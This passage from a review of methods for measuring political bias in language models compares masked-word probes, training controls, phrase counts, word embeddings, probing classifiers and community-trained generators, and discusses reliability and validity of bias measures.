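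Ceron and colleagues call this an association rather than proof of cause. There is strong reason for caution, because they also found that the four main training sets had very similar balances of opinion, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's answers would therefore correlate almost as well with a training set it wasn't trained on. The study makes it plausible that models get their views from text like this, but it can't identify which text a particular view came from, so it can't show that a particular newspaper is to blame.

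Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that much of the bias arises later, in post-training, when a company teaches a model to follow instructions and suit its users. They compared seven generative models before and after this stage by making them choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented incident. Before post-training, the log-odds of favouring China were between −0.73 and −0.15 in six of the seven. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 to 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. They call the six "near-neutral", which is generous at the lower end, since −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. They accept that the earlier versions could hold preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal.

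The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ceron and colleagues asked mostly about domestic policy, with foreign policy as one of eight issues, while Bladon and Bent asked only about clashes between pairs of countries. BERT and RoBERTa have had no post-training of this kind, but a short final stage of training can still change some of their associations a great deal. The small size of a newspaper corpus therefore does not guarantee that the associations still come mainly from the base model.

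### Newspapers differ in more than politics

A difference that comes from the newspaper may still have a cause other than its politics. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, collected 3.7 million political articles from 11 American outlets, and their records contain examples of most of the problems.

Even after Liu and colleagues balanced the collection by ideology, it had 330,166 articles from Fox News and 64,988 from CNN. Fox articles were also longer, so Fox supplied about six times as many words. If a researcher trains each model once on its outlet's text, the Fox model moves further from the base, as model A did in the invented example. If both models instead train for the same number of steps, the CNN model goes through each article about six times as often and may memorise its phrases. Cutting both collections to the same number of words and training for the same number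 of steps avoids both problems.

The CNN articles also start earlier, in January 2000, while the Breitbart articles start in January 2009, less than two weeks before Barack Obama took office. In "The president is [blank]", a CNN model would draw partly on eight years of reporting about George W. Bush that is missing from the Breitbart articles. Matching the dates removes this difference, but the outlets may still cover different topics. If a national paper mentions a senator only during a bribery inquiry, its model will predict harsher words than the model of a home-state paper that also covers the senator's work on farm subsidies.

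Quotations put other people's words into an outlet's text. When Donald Trump caught Covid-19 in 2020, Breitbart and *The Washington Times* both quoted his statement about "doing very well", while the left-leaning Daily Kos accused him of lying about the date of a positive test. Training a model on the first two outlets makes it more likely to predict "well" in sentences about Trump's health, although the assessment is Trump's own. But choosing that quotation may be a form of slant, so deleting all quotations could remove some of what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher could train one model with quotations and one without, and report how much of the difference between outlets the quotations account for.

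News agency stories make outlets look more alike than they are. Many American newspapers print stories from the Associated Press, which is also one of the 11 outlets. Liu and colleagues removed near-identical pages within each outlet but not across outlets, so an agency story printed by two outlets stays in both. If a paper relies on the agency for most of its Washington coverage, its model will resemble the agency's, whatever the paper's own columnists write.

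Repeated phrases that identify an outlet have the opposite effect. One author biography in the collection contained the words "currently serves as a senior political analyst for", followed by the name of the channel. A model trained on hundreds of copies of such a biography would learn to predict "senior" before "political", which could affect a probe such as "She is a [blank] political figure." Liu and colleagues hid the outlets' names and listed sentences that appeared more than 100 times in one outlet. If one of these sentences appeared in an article's first two or last two paragraphs, they deleted that paragraph.

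### Comparing articles on the same story

Liu and colleagues also found a way to hold the topic fixed. For each article, they searched the other outlets for reports published within three days of it and scored each candidate:

similarity = 0.4 × similarity of wording + 0.6 × overlap in the people, places and organisations named

They kept the best match from each outlet if it scored at least 0.23 and named at least one of the same people, places or organisations near the top. This produced 1,060,512 groups, averaging 4.29 articles each. They then trained RoBERTa further to give similar representations to articles in the same group if the outlets shared an ideology, and different ones if they did not. They also trained it to separate articles from the same outlet about different stories, so that it could not rely on house style.

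Matching articles by story rather than by broad topic helped with detecting a writer's stance towards a named target. *We Can Detect Your Bias* uses a method that compares articles on the same general topic. Liu and colleagues trained that method on their own articles and compared it with a version of their model that used only the two objectives just described. The topic-based method scored slightly higher at classifying ideology (68.1 against 67.3 macro F1) but clearly lower at detecting stance (58.6 against 64.1). Detecting stance is closer to what political probes attempt, so this gives some support to matching by story, although neither task tested the model's predictions for a template about a party.

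A researcher using masked-word models to compare CNN and Fox News could keep only the stories that both covered, take one article per outlet for each story, and train one model on each outlet's articles. The two sets would then match in date, event and number of articles. The average article belongs to about two of Liu and colleagues' groups, so the researcher would have to take care to use each article only once. Some pairs would still be mismatched. On two sets of articles that people had aligned by hand, the matching method had mean reciprocal ranks of 0.61 and 0.68. The score would be 1 if the correct match always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

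Any remaining difference between the models would come mostly from wording, house style, and the facts and quotations each outlet selected within a story. The design can't detect slant that comes from ignoring a story altogether, so it would measure slant more narrowly than a comparison of everything the outlets published.

### Two models trained on the same text

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times on the same books and Wikipedia articles, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. On top of each BERT they built systems that decide whom a pronoun refers to. They then measured how closely each system's gender preferences for 60 occupations matched the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Most of this variation came from BERT rather than from the pronoun systems. The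 average scores of the 25 models had a standard deviation of 0.11, which would have been about 0.05 if the choice of BERT had made no difference.

Sellam and colleagues examined five of the 25 models more closely, with 25 pronoun systems for each, and compared two of them. One averaged 0.37 and the other 0.57, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). If the first model had learned from a left-wing newspaper and the second from a right-wing one, a researcher could easily have attributed the difference to the newspapers.

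They also trained all 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. New models trained from scratch on such text for two million steps averaged 0.19, so the further training achieved about 70% of the reduction with 2.5% of the steps. The change was much larger than the loss of birthplaces in the Indian study, probably because the swapped pronouns directly contradicted the old association. But correlations in the further-trained models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so the same additional text did not produce the same result in every base model.

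A comparison of newspapers therefore needs repeated runs, and it is more efficient to pair them. For each base model, the researcher trains one copy on each newspaper and subtracts one score from the other, which cancels some of that base model's peculiarities. A standard calculation gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level:

runs per newspaper ≈ 16 × (1 − ρ) × (σ / gap)²

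Here σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, and ρ is the correlation between the two newspapers' scores when they share a base model. If the runs are not paired, ρ is zero. With σ at 0.11, as in the gender test, detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about 19 unpaired runs per newspaper. If pairing gives a ρ of 0.75, it takes about five, or slightly more in practice because five runs give only a rough estimate of σ. Detecting a gap of 0.05 takes almost 80 unpaired runs per newspaper, or about 20 paired ones. σ could be larger or smaller than 0.11 in a political probe, so a researcher would have to estimate it from a few pilot runs. Guo and colleagues used only one seed, so σ can't be estimated from their results.

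The choice of test sentences also adds uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues account for both sources with the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the models and the test items with replacement and recalculates the result each time. When they compared the further-trained models with those trained from scratch, the p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the models, 0.053 for only the occupations, and 0.132 for both. A political study could resample base models and templates in the same way.

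### Controls that a study can run

The simplest control is to shuffle the outlet labels. The researcher pools the articles from two newspapers, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, trains a model on each set and repeats the probe. Neither set represents a newspaper, so any gap between the models is due to chance. After 19 shuffles, a real gap larger than every shuffled one has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. The researcher should shuffle whole articles rather than passages, because passages from one article resemble each other and splitting them between the sets would make the sets too similar. A gap that passes this test may still come from house style, dates or topics, because shuffling also evens out those differences between the sets.

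Another control splits one newspaper's articles into two random halves and trains a model on each. If these two models differ as much as the models of two rival newspapers do, the probe cannot distinguish the newspapers. Each rival newspaper's model should also be trained on half of its articles, so that all the models have had equal training. The researcher can then split the same newspaper non-randomly, for example by date or into opinion columns and news reports. If models of CNN from 2004 and 2016 differ more than models of CNN and Fox News from 2016, differences in date could easily overwhelm a comparison between the outlets.

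These two controls can expose false differences, but they don't show that the probe would find a real one. To test that, a researcher can add 1,000 sentences about an invented senator to the newspaper's text. The researcher makes four versions, in which none, a quarter, half or all of the added sentences describe the senator as corrupt, and trains a separate model on each. The score for "corrupt" should rise with the share. The smallest share that the probe can distinguish from zero shows how strong a real association must be for the probe to detect it. Adding "The senator is not corrupt" as well would show whether denials also raise the score.

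In *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) ran a version of this test for gender. They trained 11 copies of BERT on news sentences, raising the share of sentences about men from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and did the same with ALBERT and with text from books. In "[blank] is a [occupation]", the average probability of "he" rose with the share of sentences about men, and "he" and "she" each had a probability of about 0.5 when the sentences were evenly divided.

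Kaneko and colleagues then compared five published bias scores with the planted shares. Kurita and colleagues' prior-corrected template score did worst in all four experiments, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.25. The best measure, which scores whole sentences without hiding any words, reached 0.34 to 0.60. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the template score is inaccurate, but their experiments probably don't test it fairly. Adding sentences about men makes "he" more likely everywhere, including in the sentence with both blanks that supplies the prior, so the correction removes most of what they planted. A fair test would link men to particular occupations while keeping the overall share of sentences about men constant. Similarly, a political test should plant sentences that connect one party with a quality, rather than just mention the party more often.

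It also helps to compare each trained model with its own base, as Zalkikar and Chandra do in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality* (2024). They use pairs of sentences that differ only in the group mentioned, such as "the poor" and "the rich". Their score is the percentage of pairs in which further training strengthened the model's preference for the sentence that disparages the disadvantaged group, so 50 means no overall shift. When they trained models on sentences biased against such groups, several older measures underestimated the change. The equivalent for two parties would be the percentage of templates in which the gap between them moved in one party's favour after training. This percentage shows how consistent the shift is but not how large, so a study should also report the average change.

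The last control repeats the whole comparison from a different base model. Sellam and colleagues' 25 public models were all trained on the same text, so using several of them tests whether the result depends on chance in the original training. RoBERTa's original training text was much larger and included news, so using it tests whether the result depends on that earlier text. If *The Washington Times* looks more hostile to a senator than *The New York Times* does with every base model, the difference very likely comes from the newspapers' text. If the order reverses with RoBERTa, the result depends on the base model, and the researcher could replace the senator's name with an invented one throughout both newspapers before training. The base model would then have no earlier associations with the name, though it might still link the events described to the senator.

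## Do other ways of probing give firmer answers?

Running every control on a masked-word probe can mean training dozens of models, so researchers should first check whether another method would answer their question more reliably or with less work. The four main alternatives are counting words and phrases, comparing word embeddings, training a classifier on a model's internal states, and having a model trained on one community's text write new text. A simple count is enough for common phrases, and word embeddings have a better record than masked predictions at ordering news outlets from left to right. The other two methods are more flexible, but both rely on a classifier whose errors are easy to mistake for political differences.

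### Counting words and phrases

Phrase counting usually starts from text whose politics is known. The researcher counts how often each party's politicians use a phrase, weights the phrase according to which party uses it more, and scores new text by the weights of the phrases it contains. In Congress, for example, Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to call the federal tax on inheritances the "death tax" instead of the "estate tax".

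*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) applied weights derived from the 2021 Congressional Record to 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. "Gun violence", for example, counted as Democratic language and "gas prices" as Republican. Each comment received a score from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, comments by liberal-leaning authors became more liberal on this scale, and comments by conservative-leaning authors became more conservative. The average shift was large enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side.

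Anyone can look up which phrases produced a given score, which is much harder with a language model. But an opinion expressed without any of the weighted phrases doesn't affect the score. Wang and colleagues averaged each author's scores over six months and classed anyone above or below zero as leaning one way or the other, yet 59.4% of authors came out as neutral. An author with an average of exactly zero most likely never used a weighted phrase, and some of these authors probably had strong views. Weights from Congress may also work poorly on other kinds of text, as Dutta and colleagues found with television transcripts.

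If the wording of interest is common in every source, a count is enough, and a model is worth using only for rarer wordings. For the 26,301 uses of "vote for" in the Indian election comments, the share followed by a particular name has a margin of error of at most 0.6 percentage points, if the uses are independent. For the 22 uses of "cast your vote to", the margin is about 21 points. With 400 occurrences it is about 5 points, which is enough to detect a large difference between two newspapers. A count can also separate "has won" from "has not won".

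### Word embeddings

A word embedding is a vector that represents a word, usually regardless of the sentence around it. Software learns the vectors from a body of text so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. *A scoping review on the use of natural language processing* reports that one in eight of the political polarisation studies it surveyed used embeddings. One of these studies compared the words closest to "dangerous" in speeches from the 2016 US presidential campaign and found "refugees" for Donald Trump and "prejudice" for Hillary Clinton.

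The largest study of news outlets with this method is by Rozado and al-Gharbi (2021), in *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*. They collected 27 million articles that 47 American outlets published between 1975 and 2019, and trained separate embeddings for each outlet and each five-year period. They then measured each outlet's associations in three steps:

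axis = average vector of Democratic terms − average vector of Republican terms

position of a word = cosine of the angle between its vector and the axis

association = correlation between the positions of sentiment words and their labels (positive or negative)

If an outlet's positive words lie towards the Democratic end of an axis and its negative words towards the Republican end, the association is above zero. Rozado and al-Gharbi built six such axes, using party labels, ideological labels, and the names of presidents, senators, journalists and other public figures. For 2015 to 2019, the associations correlated above 0.7 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets. They tried 19 lists of sentiment words and reported results from the one that agreed slightly better with the human ratings. The other 18 gave similar results, so this choice probably matters little.

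A correlation of 0.7 would correspond to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.49, while Guo and colleagues' masked-word rankings of ten outlets stayed below 0.2. The tasks differ, and the embedding scores drew on far more text and were each averaged over hundreds of sentiment words. Even so, the embedding result is better evidence for ordering outlets than any masked-word study has produced.

The individual associations are much harder to interpret. In one left-leaning outlet, "illegal" lay close to the conservative end of the axis. The outlet may have accused conservatives of breaking the law or quoted them on illegal immigration. Lists of negative words also mix criticism with suffering. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* notes that many lists label both "uncompassionate" and "sufferer" as negative, though only the first is a criticism. To separate the two, Rozado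 and al-Gharbi compared the political axis with 357 pairs of opposites, such as "selfish" and "unselfish". The negative words closest to the opposing side were mostly criticisms, such as "dishonest" in left-leaning outlets and "crooked" in right-leaning ones, so sympathy for victims does not explain the overall pattern.

### How the choice of words affects an embedding score

The most common embedding measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It uses two lists of words for the groups and two for the qualities, for instance pleasant and unpleasant words. For each pleasant or unpleasant word, the researcher calculates how much closer it is to Party A's words than to Party B's:

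difference(word) = average cosine with Party A's words − average cosine with Party B's words

WEAT = (average difference of pleasant words − average difference of unpleasant words) / standard deviation of all the differences

The score runs from −2 to 2. In an invented example, two pleasant words have differences of 0.06 and 0.02, and two unpleasant words have differences of −0.01 and 0.01. The averages are 0.04 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.025, and the score is 1.57 in Party A's favour. If the researcher replaces the second unpleasant word with "cancer", which has a difference of 0.07 because Party A talks more about health care, the score falls to 0.31, although neither party has changed what it writes. Longer lists reduce the effect of any single word, but the score can still be distorted if many of the words are related to one party's favourite topics. A high WEAT score also doesn't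 necessarily mean a strong association, since the original score of 1.57 is close to the maximum but comes from a difference of only 0.04 in the cosines.

Results also depend on the quality of the vectors. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, note that rare words have less reliable vectors, so a comparison of a famous senator with an obscure one would partly reflect how often the newspaper mentions each. They used four methods, two of them based on BERT, to produce embeddings from more than 500,000 news articles, and measured bias about gender, ethnicity and religion. The standard method was a poor match for expectations from psychological research on liberals and conservatives. The alternatives came closer, but none matched fully. That research describes people's attitudes, which may be a poor guide to what newspapers print, but the results show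 that the choice of embedding method can change the conclusion even with the same articles and word lists.

Embeddings have had less success at identifying biased words. Spinde and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, trained one set of embeddings on *HuffPost* and another on *Breitbart*, aligned the two, and looked for words whose vectors differed most. After removing names and short words from the top 1,000, they judged that 31% of the rest could induce bias. The paper's conclusion gives 25% and 15% instead, so this figure is hard to interpret. More importantly, the study found no statistically significant difference between biased and unbiased words in the distance between each word's two vectors. As with the masked-word rankings, the choice of stories may explain some of the differences.

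### Classifiers trained on a model's internal states

A language model represents every token as a vector at each of its layers. A researcher can train a simple classifier, often called a probe, to predict a label such as the author's party from these vectors. Field and Tsvetkov's power scores for people in the news came from a model trained this way. The method can detect information that the language model's output does not reveal, but the classifier may also learn the pattern from its own training examples.

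Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and the generative model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers. At each of the model's 32 layers, Tam trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic tweets. At layer 18, it reached an AUC of 0.935 on tweets held back from training. AUC, the area under the curve, has a simple meaning here:

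AUC = probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic tweet

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Tam also reports a Cohen's d of 1.94, meaning the average scores of the two parties' tweets were almost two standard deviations apart. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model contains more partisan information than its answers show. That may be true, but the classifier was also trained on many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model answered without any training on the task.

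Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure how much a classifier learns by itself. Their classifiers identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the internal states of an older model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A classifier can do well on this task only by memorising which label goes with which word. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

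| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two classifiers are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network could memorise random labels almost as well as it learned real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Tam used a linear classifier, which is the safer choice, but reports no control task.

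A political control task could assign each member of Congress a random party and label all of that member's tweets with it. If the classifier still did well on new tweets by the same members, it would be recognising individual members, perhaps from the names of their states or their favourite slogans. A second check would test the classifier only on members whose tweets were not in the training data. Tam does not report such a test, so part of the AUC of 0.935 could come from recognising authors.

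Recent studies use several other controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a classifier that sees only short sequences of letters from the text. If such a classifier separated Republican from Democratic tweets almost as well as Tam's did, the language model's internal states would add little. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained classifiers on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 others, with thousands of numbers for each prompt. With so few examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, so the study also trained classifiers on unrelated topics, such as food and technology, for comparison. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) tested its classifiers on a different kind of data from the training set, and their accuracy remained high, which is stronger evidence than high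 accuracy on more of the same text.

Control tasks can be misleading too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective method tested, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that a model's internal states can't help with random labels. Using more than one control is therefore better.

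### A partisan direction before and after instruction training

The weights of Tam's linear classifier define a direction in the model's internal space, and a text's position along that direction is its partisan score. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses this direction to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. Each model received 84 prompts, including "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is". Scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 for the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 for the instruction-trained model. The base model often continued political prompts in a partisan voice, while the instruction-trained model usually set out several perspectives. Tam concludes that instruction training compresses the partisan signal without removing it.

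Tam trained the classifier only on the instruction-trained model, so comparing the scores gives weaker evidence for this than it seems to. The same direction may mean something different in the base model, and Tam accepts that the base model's scores can't be read as partisan. The obvious next step would be to train a second classifier on the base model.

The instruction-trained model's scores also show how a classifier can pick up something other than politics. The model's answers were balanced, yet their scores averaged 0.169, more than twice the average for real Republican tweets (0.080). Tam traced part of this to a feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets in which the feature was strongest, so a neutral answer in the form of a list gets a more Republican score. Tam attributes most of the rest to the average position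 of the congressional tweets, and gives 0.114 for this component. But that average must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080, so the explanation is incomplete unless the figures are on different scales.

The advantage of internal states over the other methods is that researchers can change them and observe the effect. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam pushed the model's states along the partisan direction while it completed 150 prompts. "Medicare for All would" led to praise for universal coverage after a push to the left and to "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. This is evidence that the direction affects partisan output, but the effect is not reliable. "Repealing Obamacare would" led to criticism of repeal after both pushes, and Tam gives examples instead of the share of prompts that changed as expected.

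All of this concerns the model; the tweets serve only as labelled examples. To compare two newspapers, a researcher would have to run their articles through the model and score them, much as Card and colleagues did with speeches and BERT. The researcher would then need to check the classifier against human judgements of news articles, because it was trained on tweets.

### Text written by community-trained models

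A generative model trained on one community's text can complete a sentence in its own words, so the researcher doesn't have to choose an attribute or limit the answer to one token. For *CommunityLM*, Jiang and colleagues made two partisan models by training copies of GPT-2 on 4.8 million tweets each. Each model wrote 1,000 continuations of prompts such as "Joe Biden is the", and a sentiment classifier scored each continuation as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers used these scores to predict which party's supporters had rated each of 30 people and groups higher in a survey.

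| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Counting which community mentions the name more | 53.3% |
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70.0% |
| Sentiment of real tweets that mention the surname | 93.3% |
| GPT-3 with no extra training, best prompt | 93.3% |
| GPT-2 trained on each community, best prompt | 97.3% |

The trained models did best, but their lead over scoring real tweets was only about one item out of 30. GPT-3 did as well as the real tweets when the prompt began with "As a Democrat, I think" or the Republican equivalent, although nobody had trained it on either community. The survey test is therefore easy to pass with general knowledge of American politics, and most of the 30 items are as easy to predict as those on Donald Trump or the Democratic Party. The trained models' accuracy also varied with the wording, from 84.7% to 97.3% across four prompts, which Jiang and colleagues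 compared on the same 30 items.

About two thirds of the tweets that the models generated from the best prompt were copies of tweets in the training data, so it is not surprising that scoring real tweets worked almost as well. Reading or scoring the original text is better if enough of it mentions the target. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fewer passes through the training data would reduce the copying.

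*Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes training such models for individual states or congressional districts. Most districts would supply less text than a national party does, and surveys to check the results against would be harder to find.

*Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* had no survey. Wald and Pfahler trained copies of GPT-Neo on text from six online communities, including forums for Christians, Muslims and investors. Each model produced 13,300 texts about 15 social groups, which automatic classifiers then scored. All the models, including the base model, produced more positive text about rich people than about poor people. But the sentiment classifier rates the word "rich" as positive and "poor" as negative, and the texts often repeat words from the prompt. The toxicity classifier also rates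 the word "gay" by itself as highly toxic.

Comparing each model with its base removes much of this problem, because the classifier reacts to the same words in both. For the base model, the gap in sentiment between rich and poor people was 0.42. It was smaller in all six community models, at 0.09 to 0.27, so these scores don't show that the communities added any hostility towards the poor. The result for religion is more convincing. In the model trained on the Christian forum, sentiment was 0.316 for Christians and 0.080 for Muslims, compared with 0.300 and 0.170 in the base model:

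change in the gap = (0.316 − 0.080) − (0.300 − 0.170) = 0.106

Training on the forum therefore widened the gap, mainly by lowering the score for Muslims. Researchers could replace the group's name with a neutral word before scoring each text, so that the name itself wouldn't affect the classifier's score.

### Comparisons on the same text

When researchers apply several methods to the same text, the results agree more on broad questions than on details. Results from the generated and real tweets were nearly the same on which party preferred whom. Agreement was much weaker for individual comments in Wang and colleagues' study, which compared the phrase scores with seven classifiers. Every correlation was positive and statistically significant but modest, which gives little reassurance that the phrase scores and the classifiers measure the same thing.

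In *Media Bias in German News Articles*, 46 people highlighted biased words in news articles, and the researchers tried to find the same words automatically. The best combination of word lists reached an F1 score of 0.31, and adding word embeddings gave 0.30, so the more complex method didn't help here. Neither came close to matching the human readers. Rozado also reports on a study that counted words about prejudice in 27 million articles from 47 American outlets, apparently almost the same collection as in the embedding study. It can't check the embedding results because it measured how often outlets wrote about prejudice, not how they described the parties.

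None of these studies compares masked-word predictions with all four alternatives. The partisan tweets would be a good place to start, since a survey already provides the answers and a masked model could complete the same prompts. Until someone makes that comparison, researchers have to choose a method based mainly on their question.

| Method | What it observes | What it needs | What it can support |
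|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word prediction | Probability of a word in a chosen sentence | Text from each source, many templates, repeated training runs | Differences in how sources' models complete particular sentences, including rare wordings |
| Word and phrase counts | Frequency of exact wording | Enough occurrences in each source | Claims about how often sources use that wording |
| Word embeddings | Similarity of the contexts in which words appear | A large amount of text from each source, several word lists | A rough ordering of outlets by their partisan associations |
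| Classifiers on internal states | Information in a model's vectors that predicts a label | Access to the model, labelled text, control tasks, a test on new authors | Claims about what a model represents and, with interventions, what affects its output |
| Text from community-trained models | Tone of new sentences about a target | Text from each community, a tested sentiment classifier, a survey or human readers | Which of two communities writes more favourably about a target |

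## What must be shown before a result counts as evidence of bias?

With any of these methods, researchers still have to turn a score into a claim about an outlet, a party or a model. They could report the same score as "the model gives this word a higher probability than the alternatives" or as "this newspaper misleads its readers", but a probe alone supports only the first, weaker claim.

### From a preferred word to harm

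| Claim | What it needs in addition to the claim above it |
|---|---|
| The model prefers a word for one target | A comparison with another target, across many templates and several word lists |
| The text contains the association | Training controls, and passages in the text that express the association |
| Two sources differ in slant | The same measurement on matched text from both, with a larger gap than chance would produce |
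| A source is biased | A stated reference point, and evidence that the source departs from it |
| Readers or users suffer harm | A measured effect on what people believe, or on how a system treats them |

Researchers who audit a released model can leave out the rows with claims about text and sources. For example, if a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, the harm is clear regardless of what its training text contained.

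The word "bias" often leaves it unclear which claim a researcher is making. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) uses it for any answer that a generative model strongly prefers. The method is to ask the same question 30 times, record how often the most common answer appears, and then ask again in an everyday setting. One model answered "Monarch" every time it had to name a random popular butterfly. The bias counts as deep if the model still prefers that answer when asked which butterfly to print on a birthday invitation. This is a sensible test of whether a preference is stable, but a stable preference can be harmless, as a preference for one butterfly is.

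### Biased compared with what?

A difference between two newspapers doesn't show which of them, if either, is biased. *Qbias* (2023) faced this problem when it trained pairs of models on left- and right-leaning news to complete search queries. It had no way to identify biased words in the training text, so it assumed that the two models in a pair should make different predictions and measured how much their ten most likely words overlapped. A small overlap shows that the models differ, but differences in topic or house style would also produce it.

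Published definitions of media bias differ, so researchers have to state their own reference point. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), a review of research from 2019 to 2022, quotes one definition that requires "misleading or unfair judgments" and another that requires only a slanted viewpoint. An accurate article that openly expresses a point of view would be biased only under the second definition.

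One possible standard is balance, meaning that a model treats both parties the same. Balance is easy to compute but can require a model to ignore facts. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) discusses a published test that uses the sentence "People who came from [blank] are pirates" and counts a model as biased if it gives some countries a higher probability than others. A model that gave Somalia and Austria the same probability would have to ignore that Austria has no coast. Likewise, if courts have convicted politicians from only one of two parties, equal probabilities for "convicted" would be a mistake.

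Accuracy avoids this problem but requires a record from outside the news, such as court judgments. It also can't settle whether a tax cut is "reckless".

Expert judgement and public records of behaviour can help establish political positions. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare models' predicted votes with parties' real votes, then place models and parties on the same two axes using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists rate party positions. A result of this kind has a clear meaning, for instance that a model votes most like a particular party, but whether that is a bias depends on how the model ought to vote.

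The last option is to use another source as the reference. This supports only a relative claim, since "A is more hostile to Party X than B" also means that B is friendlier to Party X than A.

More data can't settle a disagreement about which reference point is right. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate this with COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant in the US justice system is to be arrested again. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high rating implied the same probability of rearrest for both groups. Both statements were true, and other researchers proved that no such system can meet both standards when the groups have different rates of rearrest. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the dispute was about values, although the participants argued in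 mathematical terms. Newspapers face a similar conflict when two parties have different records, because they can't both describe the parties alike and describe each in proportion to its record.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven kinds, drawing on political science, education and psychology. For the claim "Outlet A links Party X with corruption", the seven kinds correspond to the following questions.

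| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the score stay the same on a second measurement if the coverage has not changed? |
| Face validity | Does the result look plausible to someone who reads the outlet? |
| Content validity | Does the score cover the ways of presenting a party as corrupt, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures that researchers have already validated? |
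| Discriminant validity | Is it free of influence from unrelated things, such as article length? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict something related that played no part in the score? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded expectations, such as a rise after a bribery trial? |
| Consequential validity | What happens if people act on the score? |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues add ecological validity, which is how well a result carries over to ordinary language and use. They point out that correcting for a word's prior probability can reduce ecological validity, because the correction relies on sentences that nobody would write, such as "The [blank] is [blank]."

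Unreliability is the easiest fault to find in a measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that rates teachers by the change in their pupils' test scores. It gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the fault probably lay with the measure. A probe that puts an outlet on the left with one random seed and on the right with another is unreliable in the same way.

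A reliable measure can still be invalid. Some American health systems used software that ranked patients by predicted cost to find those who would benefit most from extra care. Black patients had less access to treatment, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with the same needs, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Even perfect predictions of cost would have been a poor measure of need. Similarly, a model can predict a newspaper's words very well while its score for "corrupt" mostly reflects how many court cases the newspaper covered.

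### What reviews of bias tests found

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked about 100 items from each part of four widely used stereotyping tests for faults such as unclear stereotypes, spelling mistakes and pairs that differ in several ways at once. Two of the tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, compare the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and an alternative. The other two test which person a model links a pronoun to. The share of items without any fault was 0% and 6% for the two parts of StereoSet, 3% for CrowS-Pairs, and 58% for Winogender, the best of the four.

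The test item that gives "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" its title was meant to test a racial stereotype, but it misspells "Norwegian", treats a nationality as a race, and is about liking salmon. Political templates can have similar flaws. Some versions of BERT ignore capital letters, so "The Greens are [blank]" could refer to either the party or vegetables.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied the design of whole tests rather than single items. They found 77 papers that proposed prompt-based or template-based tests for masked and generative models, and classified the 90 tests in them.

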